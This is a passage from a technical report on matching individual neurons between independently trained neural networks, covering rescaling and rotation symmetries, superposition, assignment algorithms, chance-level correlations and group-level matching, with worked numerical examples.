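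Correlation ignores positive rescaling, so rescaling a neuron does not affect matching by activations. For methods that compare weights, Kutomanov (2026) first removes the freedom to rescale neurons by scaling each neuron's incoming weights to a standard length and adjusting the next layer to compensate (*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*). Training may also favour some scales over others. Godfrey and colleagues note that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduces this freedom.

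In some language models, a neuron's exact counterpart can have a correlation of −1 with it, so a search for the highest correlation would miss the match. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied, for example, has gated neurons, which multiply the output of a nonlinearity by a second weighted sum of the same inputs. Reversing the sign of that second sum and of the neuron's outgoing weights reverses the sign of the neuron's output but leaves the network's function unchanged.

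If two networks differed only in the order and scale of their neurons, every neuron in one would have a partner in the other with a correlation of exactly 1, or −1 for some gated neurons. If a neuron has no such partner, the networks must differ in some other way.

### Rotating the neuron axes

The next layer can also compensate for any invertible mixing of neurons. If an invertible matrix A turns the activations X into XA, replacing the next layer's weights W with A⁻¹W cancels the change, because XAA⁻¹W = XW. The information a layer passes on therefore does not determine which axes its neurons use.

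The invented neurons B1 and B2 from the first section are a rotated and enlarged version of A2 and A3, which is why A2 had no perfect counterpart. The same happens with any two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance. Call them x₁ and x₂ in network A, and suppose that network B has the neurons

$$y_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If x₁ and x₂ have variance s, so do y₁ and y₂. The covariance of y₁ with x₁ is s/√2, so their correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The other pairs give the same figure, apart from a minus sign for y₂ and x₂:

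| | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| x₂ | 0.71 | −0.71 |

No pair of neurons correlates above 0.71. But this table is also the matrix M, whose singular values are the canonical correlations in CCA, and both are 1, so each network's neurons are exact weighted sums of the other's. If the next layer of network A uses 4x₁ + 2x₂, the next layer of network B can compute the same total as 4.24y₁ + 1.41y₂.

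Mixing more neurons lowers the correlations further. If each neuron in B is an equal mixture of n uncorrelated neurons in A, all with the same variance, its correlation with any one of them is at most 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four neurons and about 0.1 for 96. So if B is a rotation of A, a neuron should have several mediocre matches and no good one, even though CCA finds perfect agreement.

The later layers may not push training toward any particular set of axes. Networks commonly start from random weights whose distribution is rotationally symmetric, so no direction is more likely than any other. Kornblith and colleagues argue that, in this case, applying a fixed rotation to a layer's activations changes neither the possible courses of training nor their probabilities. If anything does favour the neuron axes, the obvious candidate is the nonlinearity that produces the activations.

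### How a nonlinearity resists rotation

ReLU acts on each neuron's total separately, so rotating the totals before ReLU can give a different result from rotating them afterward. Suppose a layer of two neurons has the totals (3, −1) for one input and (3, −3) for another. ReLU turns both into (3, 0), so later layers receive the same values for both inputs. If we first rotate the totals as in the example above, they become (1.41, 2.83) and (0, 4.24). None of these numbers is negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the inputs remain distinct. No adjustment to the next layer can make the two networks equivalent, because it would have to turn (3, 0) into two different results.

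Godfrey and colleagues worked out which changes do not have this problem. For a nonlinearity σ, they look for every invertible matrix A that has an invertible partner B such that

$$\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for every } z$$

They call the set of such matrices the *intertwiner group* of σ. For a matrix in this set, applying A before the nonlinearity is equivalent to applying B after it, so the next layer can cancel the change. The set depends on the nonlinearity:

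| Nonlinearity | Changes that the next layer can cancel |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible mixing |
| ReLU | Reordering, and scaling by positive numbers |
| Leaky ReLU (shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them) | The same as for ReLU |
| Sigmoid (squeezes every number into the range 0 to 1) | Reordering only |
| A power, such as z² | Reordering, and scaling by any numbers except zero |

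*Relative Representations* (2024) extends the pattern to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use. With GELU, too, every change of this kind combines a reordering with a scaling.

For ReLU, the next layer can cancel exactly those changes that map the positive halves of the neuron axes onto one another. Godfrey and colleagues also proved that, conversely, the set of changes the next layer can cancel determines the axes, apart from their signs. The neuron axes of a ReLU layer are thus a *privileged basis*, a set of axes that the network's structure or training singles out. The argument does not cover a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, because no nonlinearity acts on its coordinates one by one.

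To test the theory, Godfrey and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to about 87% accuracy. Just before one of the ReLUs, they either randomly reordered the activations and scaled them by random positive factors, or randomly rotated them. They then froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The network lost much less accuracy after reordering and scaling than after rotation.

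Network dissection, which counts how many neurons in an image model line up with labelled concepts, can test whether the neuron axes are especially meaningful to people. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, rotating a layer away from its neuron axes lowered the count. After the ReLU was removed from the studied outputs and the model was retrained, rotation no longer lowered it. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks a nonlinearity at that point, rotation raised the count. Both models without the ReLU had far fewer concept-aligned units on any axes, so rotation had less room to lower the count.

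### Why privileged axes need not be shared

A nonlinearity makes the neuron axes privileged within each network, but it does not determine which features lie along them. One network might have a neuron for dogs and a neuron for cats, while another has a neuron for fur and a neuron for pointed ears. Both sets of axes would be privileged, but they would represent different features. For two networks to agree, something about the data or the task must favour the same features in both. Li and colleagues suggest that a direction recurs across networks when it is important enough, independent enough of the others, or privileged in some other way.

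The theorem also requires exact equality for every possible input, whereas a trained network only has to do well on the inputs it receives. When a layer's totals are positive both before and after a rotation, ReLU leaves them unchanged and so doesn't rule out the rotation. For example, neurons A2 and A3 and their rotated counterparts, B1 and B2, never output a negative number. Some rotation is therefore still possible between ReLU layers, especially among neurons that are active on most inputs.

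Godfrey and colleagues measured how much of the difference between trained networks can be explained by reordering and scaling channels. They connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a *stitching layer*, and trained only that layer. When the stitching layer could apply any linear mixing of channels plus a constant, the joined network came close to the original networks' accuracy of about 91%. When it could only reorder channels and scale them by positive numbers, the joined network lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy at all but one of the layers tested. Low-rank mixing, which can combine channels but only along a few directions, did worse despite having more adjustable parameters.

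Differences in the order and scale of neurons thus account for much of the difference between these networks, but an appreciable gap remains. Godfrey and colleagues take this as confirmation that one network's neurons are not simply a reordering of the other's. Their search for the best reordering was approximate and may have missed a better one, so the true gap could be smaller.

### Different numbers of neurons for the same features

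Even without any rotation, two networks may devote different numbers of neurons to the same part of the task. Li and colleagues imagine one network that spans a subspace of human faces with six neurons and another that spans it with five. One-to-one matching can give good partners to at most five of the six, and the sixth is paired with a leftover neuron that may be almost unrelated to faces. If neurons may share partners, the sixth can be paired with its best match among the five. A large gap between the two kinds of matching is therefore a sign of unequal allocation. Li and colleagues offered the face example as a hypothesis to explain such a gap and did not identify the six neurons.

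Networks may also divide a subject more or less finely. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) describes versions of an image model spanning a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered coarser concepts, so a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car where a larger version had separate neurons for specific cars.

Suppose that a coarse neuron outputs 1 for any car and 0 otherwise, that cars appear in a fraction p of the pictures, and that another network has one neuron for each of k equally common kinds of car. The correlation between the coarse neuron and any of the specific ones is

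$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1 - p}{k - p}}$$

If cars appear in a tenth of the pictures, the correlation between the coarse neuron and each specific neuron is 0.69 for two kinds of car and 0.48 for four. With four kinds, all four specific neurons would have the coarse neuron as their best partner, but a one-to-one matching could pair it with only one of them.

The correlation of 0.69 is almost the same as the 0.71 from the rotated pair, so a correlation alone is not enough to identify its cause. Weighted sums distinguish the two cases. After a rotation, each network's neurons can be written as weighted sums of the other's. With coarse and fine neurons, this works in only one direction. Adding the fine neurons gives the coarse one, but the fine neurons can't be recovered from the coarse one because its activation doesn't distinguish one kind of car from another.

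### Superposition

So far this section has treated each neuron as representing one feature, or a rotated mixture of features that weighted sums can separate. But many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated features, which makes them *polysemantic*. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

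The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* credits this explanation to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Anthropic researchers. Superposition works best when features are rare, because features that share neurons then seldom appear together.

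A toy case needs only three features and two neurons. Network A has neurons p and q, and network B has neurons r and s:

| Feature present | p | q | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If p and q are the outputs of network A's two neurons, the next layer can detect a cat with ReLU(p − q), a car with ReLU(q − p) and a tree with ReLU(p + q − 1). Each formula gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other two. The scheme fails when a cat and a car appear together, because both neurons then output 1 and the next layer wrongly detects a tree. Network B works the same way, except that cats rather than trees activate both of its neurons.

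Both networks detect the same three features, but their neurons do not all match. If the features occur independently and equally often, and their effects add up, p correlates perfectly with s, but q correlates at only 0.5 with both r and s because it shares one of its two features with each. Even the perfect correlation between p and s is not evidence that either neuron detects a single feature, since both respond to cats and trees.

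Weighted sums of neurons would remove the mismatch if the layers differed only by a rotation, but the two canonical correlations are 1 and 1/3, so the layers span different subspaces. Superposition can therefore lower CCA and PWCCA scores as well as the correlations between neurons. To find the agreement, a procedure would have to separate the features within each network before comparing them.

When each network has only two neurons, there are few ways to combine the features. With 1,000 features, however, there are 499,500 possible pairs, so two networks that combined features arbitrarily would seldom choose the same ones. According to Cammarata, the theory implies that a network could pack its features in many almost equally good ways, so knowing which features share a neuron tells us almost nothing.

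Cammarata rejects the theory as an account of the image model in which researchers first studied the phenomenon, and argues that a neuron's apparently unrelated roles mostly grow out of one another during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If neurons usually develop this way, two networks could each have a neuron with the same original role but different later ones. The correlation between those two neurons would be below 1 but higher than arbitrary packing predicts.

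Others still regard superposition as the main difficulty. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the premise that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, arguing that the residual stream needs compression much more and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as features extracted with a separately trained network.

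A neuron can also look more mixed when judged by its inputs than by its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Another network might use a separate neuron for each context. Each of those neurons would then match the Llama neuron's activations only partly, although all three add the same word.

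### Features that only one network learns

Some neurons may have no counterpart because the other network never learned the feature. Li and colleagues explained the worst matches between their networks this way, and inferred that networks do not always learn rare features. They qualified this explanation, writing that the other network had not learned these features, "at least not by a single neuron". They also compared neurons only within the same layer, so a missing counterpart could be one layer earlier or later.

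A one-to-one matching between layers of equal size still gives such a neuron a partner, so a list of pairs does not show which features are missing. The correlations are more informative, but a low correlation could also come from rotation, unequal allocation or superposition. Predicting the neuron from a weighted sum of all the neurons in the other layer can rule out rotation but not superposition. In the toy case, weighted sums of r and s account for only a third of the variance of q, even though network B detects both cars and trees.

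## Matching neurons one to one by their activations

To look for matching neurons in their copies of AlexNet, Li and colleagues ran the same images through two of the networks. For each layer, they correlated the activations of every neuron in one network with those of every neuron in the other. They then chose pairs from the resulting table of correlations.

### Recording and correlating the activations

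Li and colleagues used every image in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For convolutional layers, they treated each position in each image as a separate input. The first layer, conv1, has a 55-by-55 grid of positions, so each image adds 3,025 numbers to a neuron's activation vector.

Li and colleagues had modified AlexNet for this comparison. The original network ran on two graphics processors, and in three of its layers each neuron received input from only half of the previous layer's channels. They connected all the channels so that any grouping of neurons would come from training and not from the hardware.

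Sorting neurons by some simple property takes less computation than correlating every pair, but does not match them well. Uriot and Izzo (2020), in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, describe an earlier scheme that sorted neurons by the constant each one adds before its nonlinearity, and object that it takes no account of what the neurons do. Average activity is also unreliable. In the second layer of one of Li and colleagues' networks, a neuron that responded to horizontal lines had an average output of 121.8. Similar neurons in two of the other networks averaged about 27, and the fourth network had no such neuron among its eight most active.

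### Two ways to choose partners

Let r_ij be the correlation between neuron i in the first network and neuron j in the second. *Semi-matching* gives each neuron in the first network its most correlated partner, so the total is

$$S_{\text{semi}} = \sum_i \max_j r_{ij}$$

Several neurons can share a partner. *One-to-one matching* uses every neuron exactly once. It looks for the assignment π, which gives neuron i the partner π(i), with the highest total:

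$$S_{\text{one}} = \max_{\pi} \sum_i r_{i,\pi(i)}$$

Suppose that the first network has neurons 1, 2 and 3, the second has neurons X, Y and Z, and their correlations are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Semi-matching pairs neurons 1 and 2 with X, and neuron 3 with Y. The total is 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.40 = 2.15, but X appears twice and Z not at all. The best one-to-one matching pairs 1 with Y, 2 with X and 3 with Z, for a total of 1.95. It pairs neuron 1 with Y because moving neuron 1 from X to Y lowers the total by only 0.10, whereas moving neuron 2 would lower it by 0.55. The semi-matching total is always at least as high as the one-to-one total, because it adds up the highest number in every row.

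Semi-matching also depends on which network comes first. If we start from the second network, X and Y both pair with neuron 1, and Z pairs with neuron 3. The total is then 2.00, and neuron 2 is left out. Uriot and Izzo, who wanted to combine the weights of two networks, point out that a copy of the second network rebuilt from semi-matched partners may contain some neurons twice and lack others, so it may no longer compute the same function. One-to-one matching only reorders the neurons, which leaves the function intact.

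One-to-one matching maximises the total correlation, so it can split even a perfectly correlated pair. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 are in one network and X and Y are in the other. Neurons 1 and X respond identically, 1 correlates with Y at 0.95, 2 with X at 0.95, and 2 with Y at 0.81. Keeping 1 with X gives a total of 1.81, while splitting them gives 1.90. This can happen when a layer contains several near-duplicate neurons. Dravid and colleagues instead keep only pairs in which each neuron is the other's best match. In this example, that rule keeps only 1 and X, the pair that one-to-one matching splits.

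### How an assignment solver works

The simplest way to build a one-to-one matching is to pair the two neurons with the highest correlation, remove both, and repeat. In the example, this pairs 1 with X (0.90), then 3 with Y (0.40), which leaves 2 with Z (0.20), for a total of only 1.50. Checking all six possible assignments would find a higher total, but a real layer has far too many to check.

The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best assignment without checking them all. In one version, we first replace each correlation with its shortfall from the highest correlation in its row:

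| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |

We now want to make the total shortfall as small as possible. Every one-to-one matching takes one number from each row and one from each column, so adding or subtracting a constant throughout a row or column changes every matching's total by the same amount, and the best matching stays the best. If these changes produce a table with no negative numbers and a complete matching made of zeros, no other matching can have a smaller total.

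Column Z has no zero yet, so we subtract its smallest number, 0.10. Neurons 1 and 2 still have a zero only under X, and they cannot both have it. The smallest number elsewhere in their rows is 0.10, so we subtract 0.10 from both rows and add 0.10 to column X to keep its entries from becoming negative:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

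The zeros now contain a complete matching, which pairs 1 with Y, 2 with X and 3 with Z. The two adjustments also explain the difference between the totals for the two kinds of matching. Some neuron must be matched with Z, which lowers the total by at least 0.10, and the conflict over X lowers it by another 0.10. Subtracting both from the semi-matching total of 2.15 gives 1.95.

Larger tables need more rounds of adjustment, but the work of pairing grows only with the cube of the number of neurons. For n inputs and p neurons in each layer, Uriot and Izzo estimate that the whole procedure takes about np² operations to compute the correlations plus p³ to pair the neurons. The correlations therefore take longer when there are more inputs than neurons.

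Li and colleagues attribute their one-to-one matching to a different method, the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm. The standard version matches as many neurons as possible using only allowed pairs, and ignores how good those pairs are. If we allowed every pair with a correlation above 0.25 in the example, it could match 1 with X, 2 with Y and 3 with Z, for a total of 1.50, instead of returning the best matching. But Li and colleagues describe their objective as the highest sum of correlations, so they presumably used an adapted version or another solver. Any exact solver for that objective would reach the same total.

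Standard software now includes such solvers. The one in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, can maximise a total directly. It also accepts layers of unequal size, leaving some neurons in the larger layer unpaired.

Uriot and Izzo also tried pairing neurons through CCA. They went through the canonical directions from the highest correlation to the lowest, and for each one paired the two neurons, one from each network, that contributed most strongly to it with the same sign. If one of these neurons was already paired, they took the next strongest. This matches neurons one to one, but two neurons paired this way may not correlate well with each other, because a canonical direction can mix many neurons.

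### What the matching of AlexNet showed

In conv1, Li and colleagues found that the best semi-matched pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. They also looked at the image patch that most activated each neuron. In the first three layers, the best pairs were nearly perfect counterparts, while the worst had little in common. Semi-matching and one-to-one matching chose the same partner for most neurons, especially those with high correlations. Where the two methods differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match.

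The share of neurons without a match above 0.5 varied greatly between layers. The last column converts the percentages Li and colleagues reported into approximate neuron counts.

| Layer | Neurons | No match above 0.5 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 16 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 95 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 242 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 353 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 192 |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard, because one neuron then accounts linearly for only a quarter of the other's variance. Even so, only about 31 of the 384 neurons in conv4 met it.

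Li and colleagues also wrote that the average correlation was highest in conv1 and conv5 and lower in between. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of 75% for conv5, since conv2 and conv3 both had smaller shares of unmatched neurons. An average can rank layers differently from a threshold, but the same paragraph of their paper describes conv1 and conv2 as more alike across networks than the three later layers. The percentages support at most a partial recovery in conv5 after the low point in conv4.

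The percentages also come from only one pair of networks, although Li and colleagues had trained four. The researchers presented these percentages as a shortage of one-to-one matches. If they counted only one-to-one partners, some of the unmatched neurons may have a partner above 0.5 that the solver assigned to another neuron, so the share of neurons with no partner above 0.5 could be lower.

The choice of correlation as the measure seems to have mattered less, since mutual information gave much the same pairs. Li and colleagues estimated mutual information from 60,000 random samples by sorting each neuron's activations into bins that each held 5% of the values, plus an extra bin for values around zero. These bins show whether an activation is among the highest, but not how high it is. Correlation gives extreme values a lot of weight, and the highest activations in conv1 often exceeded 2,000,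 while even the most active neurons averaged only about 100. Since the best pairs in conv1 barely changed under mutual information, a few extreme activations are unlikely to explain their high correlations.

On a much easier task, Uriot and Izzo found closer matches. They trained 400 small networks, each with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons, to recognise handwritten digits, and compared them in 200 pairs. Each pair of networks had, on average, 203 pairs of neurons with a correlation of at least 0.7. They suggested that the digits are so simple that each neuron learns to recognise just one digit. If that is right, each network has about 51 neurons per digit, and a neuron for sevens may correlate well with dozens of neurons in the other network. High correlations would then show that the networks have the same kinds of neuron, but not that each neuron has one identifiable partner.

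### How high a match can arise by chance

Later comparisons of vision networks have also found some agreement between individual neurons. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), which summarises this work, reports that one-to-one matching scores are meaningfully above chance. But the chance level is much higher for a best match than for a random pair, because a search through enough unrelated neurons will find some that correlate well.

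Statisticians call this maximum spurious correlation. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, illustrate it with gene activity measured in 90 people. A standard selection method picked 25 of 47,292 measurements, and their weighted sum had a correlation of 0.92 with the activity of one gene. Fan and colleagues argue that such a correlation is hard to call genuine unless it exceeds the 90th or 95th percentile of the best correlations that the same search would find among unrelated variables.

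For a search that picks a single best candidate, Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, derived a simple formula. Take N candidates and one normally distributed variable that is unrelated to all of them, with n independent observations of each. If N is large, the highest correlation, ignoring sign, is very unlikely to be much above

$$\sqrt{1 - N^{-2/(n-2)}} \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n}}$$

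The approximation holds when ln N is small compared with n. If the candidates are also normally distributed and independent of each other, the highest correlation is close to this value.

A layer's activations on 10 million inputs are not 10 million independent observations. Many inputs resemble each other, and the activations may vary mainly along a limited number of directions. For a rough illustration, we can replace n with an *effective dimension* D, the number of independent directions along which the activations vary to a similar degree. The approximate formula then gives these chance levels for the best match:

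| Number of candidates | D = 100 | D = 1,000 | D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 4,096 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 98,304 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The last row corresponds to searching all the MLP neurons of a language model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. With D = 100, the exact formula gives 0.46 for this row instead of 0.48. None of these numbers was measured on a real network, but they show that the chance level depends much more on the effective dimension than on the number of candidates. Searching 98,304 neurons instead of 4,096 raises the chance level only slightly, while reducing D from 1,000 to 100 roughly triples it.

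Li and colleagues did not report a chance level, and in conv1 chance alone may produce correlations as high as their threshold of 0.5. Each conv1 neuron computes a weighted sum of the 363 colour values in an 11-by-11 patch of the image. Broad, gradual changes in brightness account for much of the variation in natural photographs, so the effective dimension of these patches may be far below 363. If it were about 34, the best match among 96 candidates would reach 0.5 by chance. Chance cannot plausibly explain the correlations near 1, but if later layers have a higher effective dimension, using the same threshold for every layer makes conv1 look better matched relative to them than it is.

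Researchers can also estimate chance levels from the networks themselves, as Dravid and colleagues did for language models of up to 30 billion parameters. First, they applied their matching procedure to untrained networks and found very few matches. Second, they shuffled the inputs for one of two trained models, much as Gröger and colleagues did to correct similarity indexes. Shuffling keeps the distribution of each neuron's activations but removes any shared response to the inputs. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and the number no longer grew steadily with model size.

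Shuffling can underestimate the correlations expected by chance when neighbouring inputs resemble each other, as the frames of a video do. Two unrelated neurons that both change slowly may rise and fall together for a while, and shuffling breaks up those stretches. In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared models that process video, sound and text, using the Hungarian algorithm to pair features extracted from the models' activations. To avoid the problem with shuffling, they shifted one model's activations in time and moved the part that ran off the end back to the beginning. They repeated the matching for every shift, so the chance correlations also came from the best pairing available. The correlations were higher in the real alignment than in any shifted one.

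Beating a shuffled or shifted baseline shows that two networks respond to the inputs in related ways, not that they share neuron axes. Two layers that span the same subspace along unrelated axes would also beat this baseline, because shuffling destroys the shared subspace. A stricter baseline is to randomly rotate one network's layer, which preserves the subspace, and check whether the actual neurons match better than the rotated mixtures. Gurnee and colleagues used a baseline of this kind for their GPT-2 models.

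### The choice of inputs and rarely active neurons

The correlation between two neurons depends on the inputs used to measure it. In the example with four pictures at the start of the report, A2 correlates at 0.71 with both B1 and B2. Leaving out the cat or the dog lowers both correlations to 0.50, and leaving out the car or the truck raises both to 0.87. Using more inputs makes a correlation more stable, but its value still depends on how often each kind of input appears, so a collection with many dogs gives more weight to how similarly the neurons respond to dogs.

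Neurons that are rarely active are the hardest to match. If a neuron never responds to any of the inputs, its activation vector is constant and the correlation is undefined. If it responds to only a few, those few almost entirely determine the correlation. Suppose each neuron responds to only 2 of 1,000 inputs, chosen at random for that neuron, and always with the same strength. Two neurons that share one of their two inputs correlate at 0.50. Among 1,000 unrelated candidates, we would expect about four to share at least one input with a given neuron, so its best match would almost always correlate at 0.50 or more. The formula for normally distributed activations gives a chance level of only 0.12.

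Rarity can also hide a genuine match. Suppose that two neurons both output 1 when a feature is present and 0 otherwise, but that the second neuron also has unrelated background variation with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the feature appears in a fraction p of the inputs, the correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{p(1-p) + 0.01}}$$

The correlation between the two neurons is 0.95 for a feature that appears in a tenth of the inputs, but only 0.30 for one that appears in a thousandth. The neurons respond to the feature in the same way in both cases. The correlation is lower for the rare feature because background variation then accounts for most of the variance in the second neuron's activations.

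This weakens one conclusion that Li and colleagues drew from the worst matches, that some networks never learn certain rare features. They noticed that the least active neurons in the second layer seemed to respond to rare, specific concepts. For such neurons, a low correlation could mean that the other network lacks the feature, or that the matching neuron there also responds weakly to other things. Testing each neuron on inputs that contain its feature more often would help distinguish these cases. In the example above, if one in ten pictures contained the feature, the correlation would rise from 0.30 to 0.95, whereas a network that had never learned the feature would still have no good match.

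## Matching groups of neurons

Some neurons, like A2 in the invented example from the first section, have no good single partner in the other network but are weighted sums of a few neurons there. One-to-one matching gives A2 a mediocre partner, while a procedure that allows several partners finds an exact match. Allowing more partners also makes a good fit less informative, because a weighted sum of enough neurons can fit almost anything. A good fit from a few neurons is therefore better evidence of a correspondence than one that needs the whole layer.

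### Predicting a neuron from a few others

After pairing AlexNet neurons one to one, Li and colleagues trained a *mapping layer*, which predicts each neuron in one network as a weighted sum of the neurons in the same layer of another. If X and Y are the two activation matrices and W is the matrix of weights, training tries to minimise

$$\lVert Y - XW \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is an *L1 penalty*, which grows with the absolute size of every weight and so drives many weights to exactly zero. With λ = 0, every neuron can contribute to every prediction, and fewer do as λ increases. Li and colleagues first scaled all neurons to have a mean of zero and the same standard deviation, because otherwise the most active neurons would have dominated the error.

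The table shows the average prediction error for several values of λ.

| Layer | λ = 0 | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.484 | 0.517 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.518 | 0.514 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.497 | 0.496 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.489 | 0.488 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.477 |

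The strongest penalty presumably makes nearly all the weights zero, so we should expect an error of about 0.5 from a mapping that predicts nothing. Relative to that baseline, the mapping without a penalty accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in conv1, a quarter in conv2 and very little in conv4 and conv5.

In conv1 and conv2, a penalty of 0.001 set most weights to zero but hardly raised the error. For conv1, Li and colleagues chose a slightly stronger penalty, which used an average of 4.7 of the 96 neurons for each prediction and gave an error of 0.235. For conv2, a penalty of 0.001 left an average of 2.5 of the 256 neurons. They inferred that one or a few neurons are enough to predict each neuron in the other network. The results support only the weaker claim that a few neurons predict almost as well as the whole layer. In conv2 neither predicts well, since an error of 0.392 leaves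 more than three-quarters of the variance unexplained.

From conv3 upward, the errors were high at every penalty, and Li and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about these layers. Either the networks had learned different representations, or training had produced a poor mapping. The table offers some evidence of poor training, because a small penalty gave a lower error than no penalty in every layer. A penalty cannot improve the best possible fit to the training data, and overfitting is unlikely with so many image positions, so the mappings without a penalty had probably not finished training.

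In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating the best linear map directly. They fed one network's mapped activations into the remaining layers of the other and measured the combined network's accuracy. This worked fairly well at almost every layer of a ten-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, though in other networks accuracy collapsed at some layers. Linear prediction can therefore succeed deep inside a network, at least in small networks on an easier task than ImageNet.

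Predictions from only a few neurons worked less well. When Csiszárik and colleagues added an L1 penalty, accuracy fell sharply once about 80% to 90% of the weights were zero. In a layer of 64 neurons, that would leave each neuron with 6 to 13 partners. Li and colleagues found even sparser mappings for conv1 and conv2, with about 95% and 99% of the weights at zero, but they did not test whether a network could run on the predicted activations.

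### Clustering neurons from both networks

If a few neurons in each network predict one another, they may span the same small subspace. To look for such groups in conv1, Li and colleagues put all 192 neurons from the two networks into one table of prediction weights. They then used *agglomerative clustering*: they merged the two neurons with the largest weight between them into a cluster and repeated the step, using average weights to compare clusters, until one cluster was left. Most of the earliest merges joined one neuron from each network. Slightly larger clusters contained several neurons from each network, including two clusters with four from each.

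Agglomerative clustering never undoes a merge, so an early mistake affects all later merges. Li and colleagues therefore also tried *spectral clustering*, which divides all the neurons at once. It starts from a graph that links any two neurons, from the same network or different ones, whose correlation exceeds a threshold. Let C be the matrix of link strengths, and let D be the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total link strength. The eigenvectors of D − C with the smallest eigenvalues give each neuron coordinates that place strongly linked neurons close together. The k-means algorithm then groups neurons that are near each other.

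With a threshold of 0.2, the links between networks A and B are A1–B3, A2–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B2. The graph splits into {A1, B3}, which is the pair of proportional neurons, and {A2, A3, B1, B2}, which contains the two pairs that differ by a rotation. Clustering therefore recovers both kinds of correspondence.

In conv2 of AlexNet, one cluster contained four neurons from the first network and three from the second that all responded to green objects. Another contained three neurons from each network that responded to red and magenta objects. Some clusters contained neurons from only one network. The green cluster fits the hypothesis that networks use different numbers of neurons for the same subject. But the threshold for conv2 was a correlation of 0.2, which is weak, and neurons that respond to similar images don't necessarily span the same subspace.

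Li and colleagues concluded that the first two layers use a mixture of codes. They took neurons with a good one-to-one partner as evidence of a local code, and neurons that had no such partner but could be predicted from a few neurons in the other network as evidence of a *slightly distributed* code. They also concluded that networks share small subspaces but not the particular neurons that span them. Their evidence for this comes mostly from conv1, where the predictions were reasonably accurate.

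### Defining a match between two groups

Wang and colleagues considered these methods heuristic and replaced them with a definition. Let X be a set of neurons from a layer of one network and Y a set from the same layer of another, and write z_v for the activation vector of neuron v. The pair (X, Y) is an *ε-approximate match* if

$$\text{dist}(z_x, \text{span}(Y)) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert z_x \rVert \;\text{ for every } x \in X, \qquad \text{dist}(z_y, \text{span}(X)) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert z_y \rVert \;\text{ for every } y \in Y$$

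The distance is the length of what remains of a neuron's activation vector after subtracting the closest weighted sum of the other group's activation vectors. Every neuron in each group must therefore be close to a weighted sum of the neurons in the other group. When ε = 0, the match is exact and the two groups span the same subspace.

The tolerance ε applies to lengths, so its square is the largest share of a neuron's squared length that may remain unexplained. When ε is 0.3, that share is 9%, so the other group must explain at least 91%. For comparison, the last column gives the correlation that two single neurons would need if their activations averaged zero.

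| ε | Squared length explained, at least | Correlation needed for a one-to-one match |
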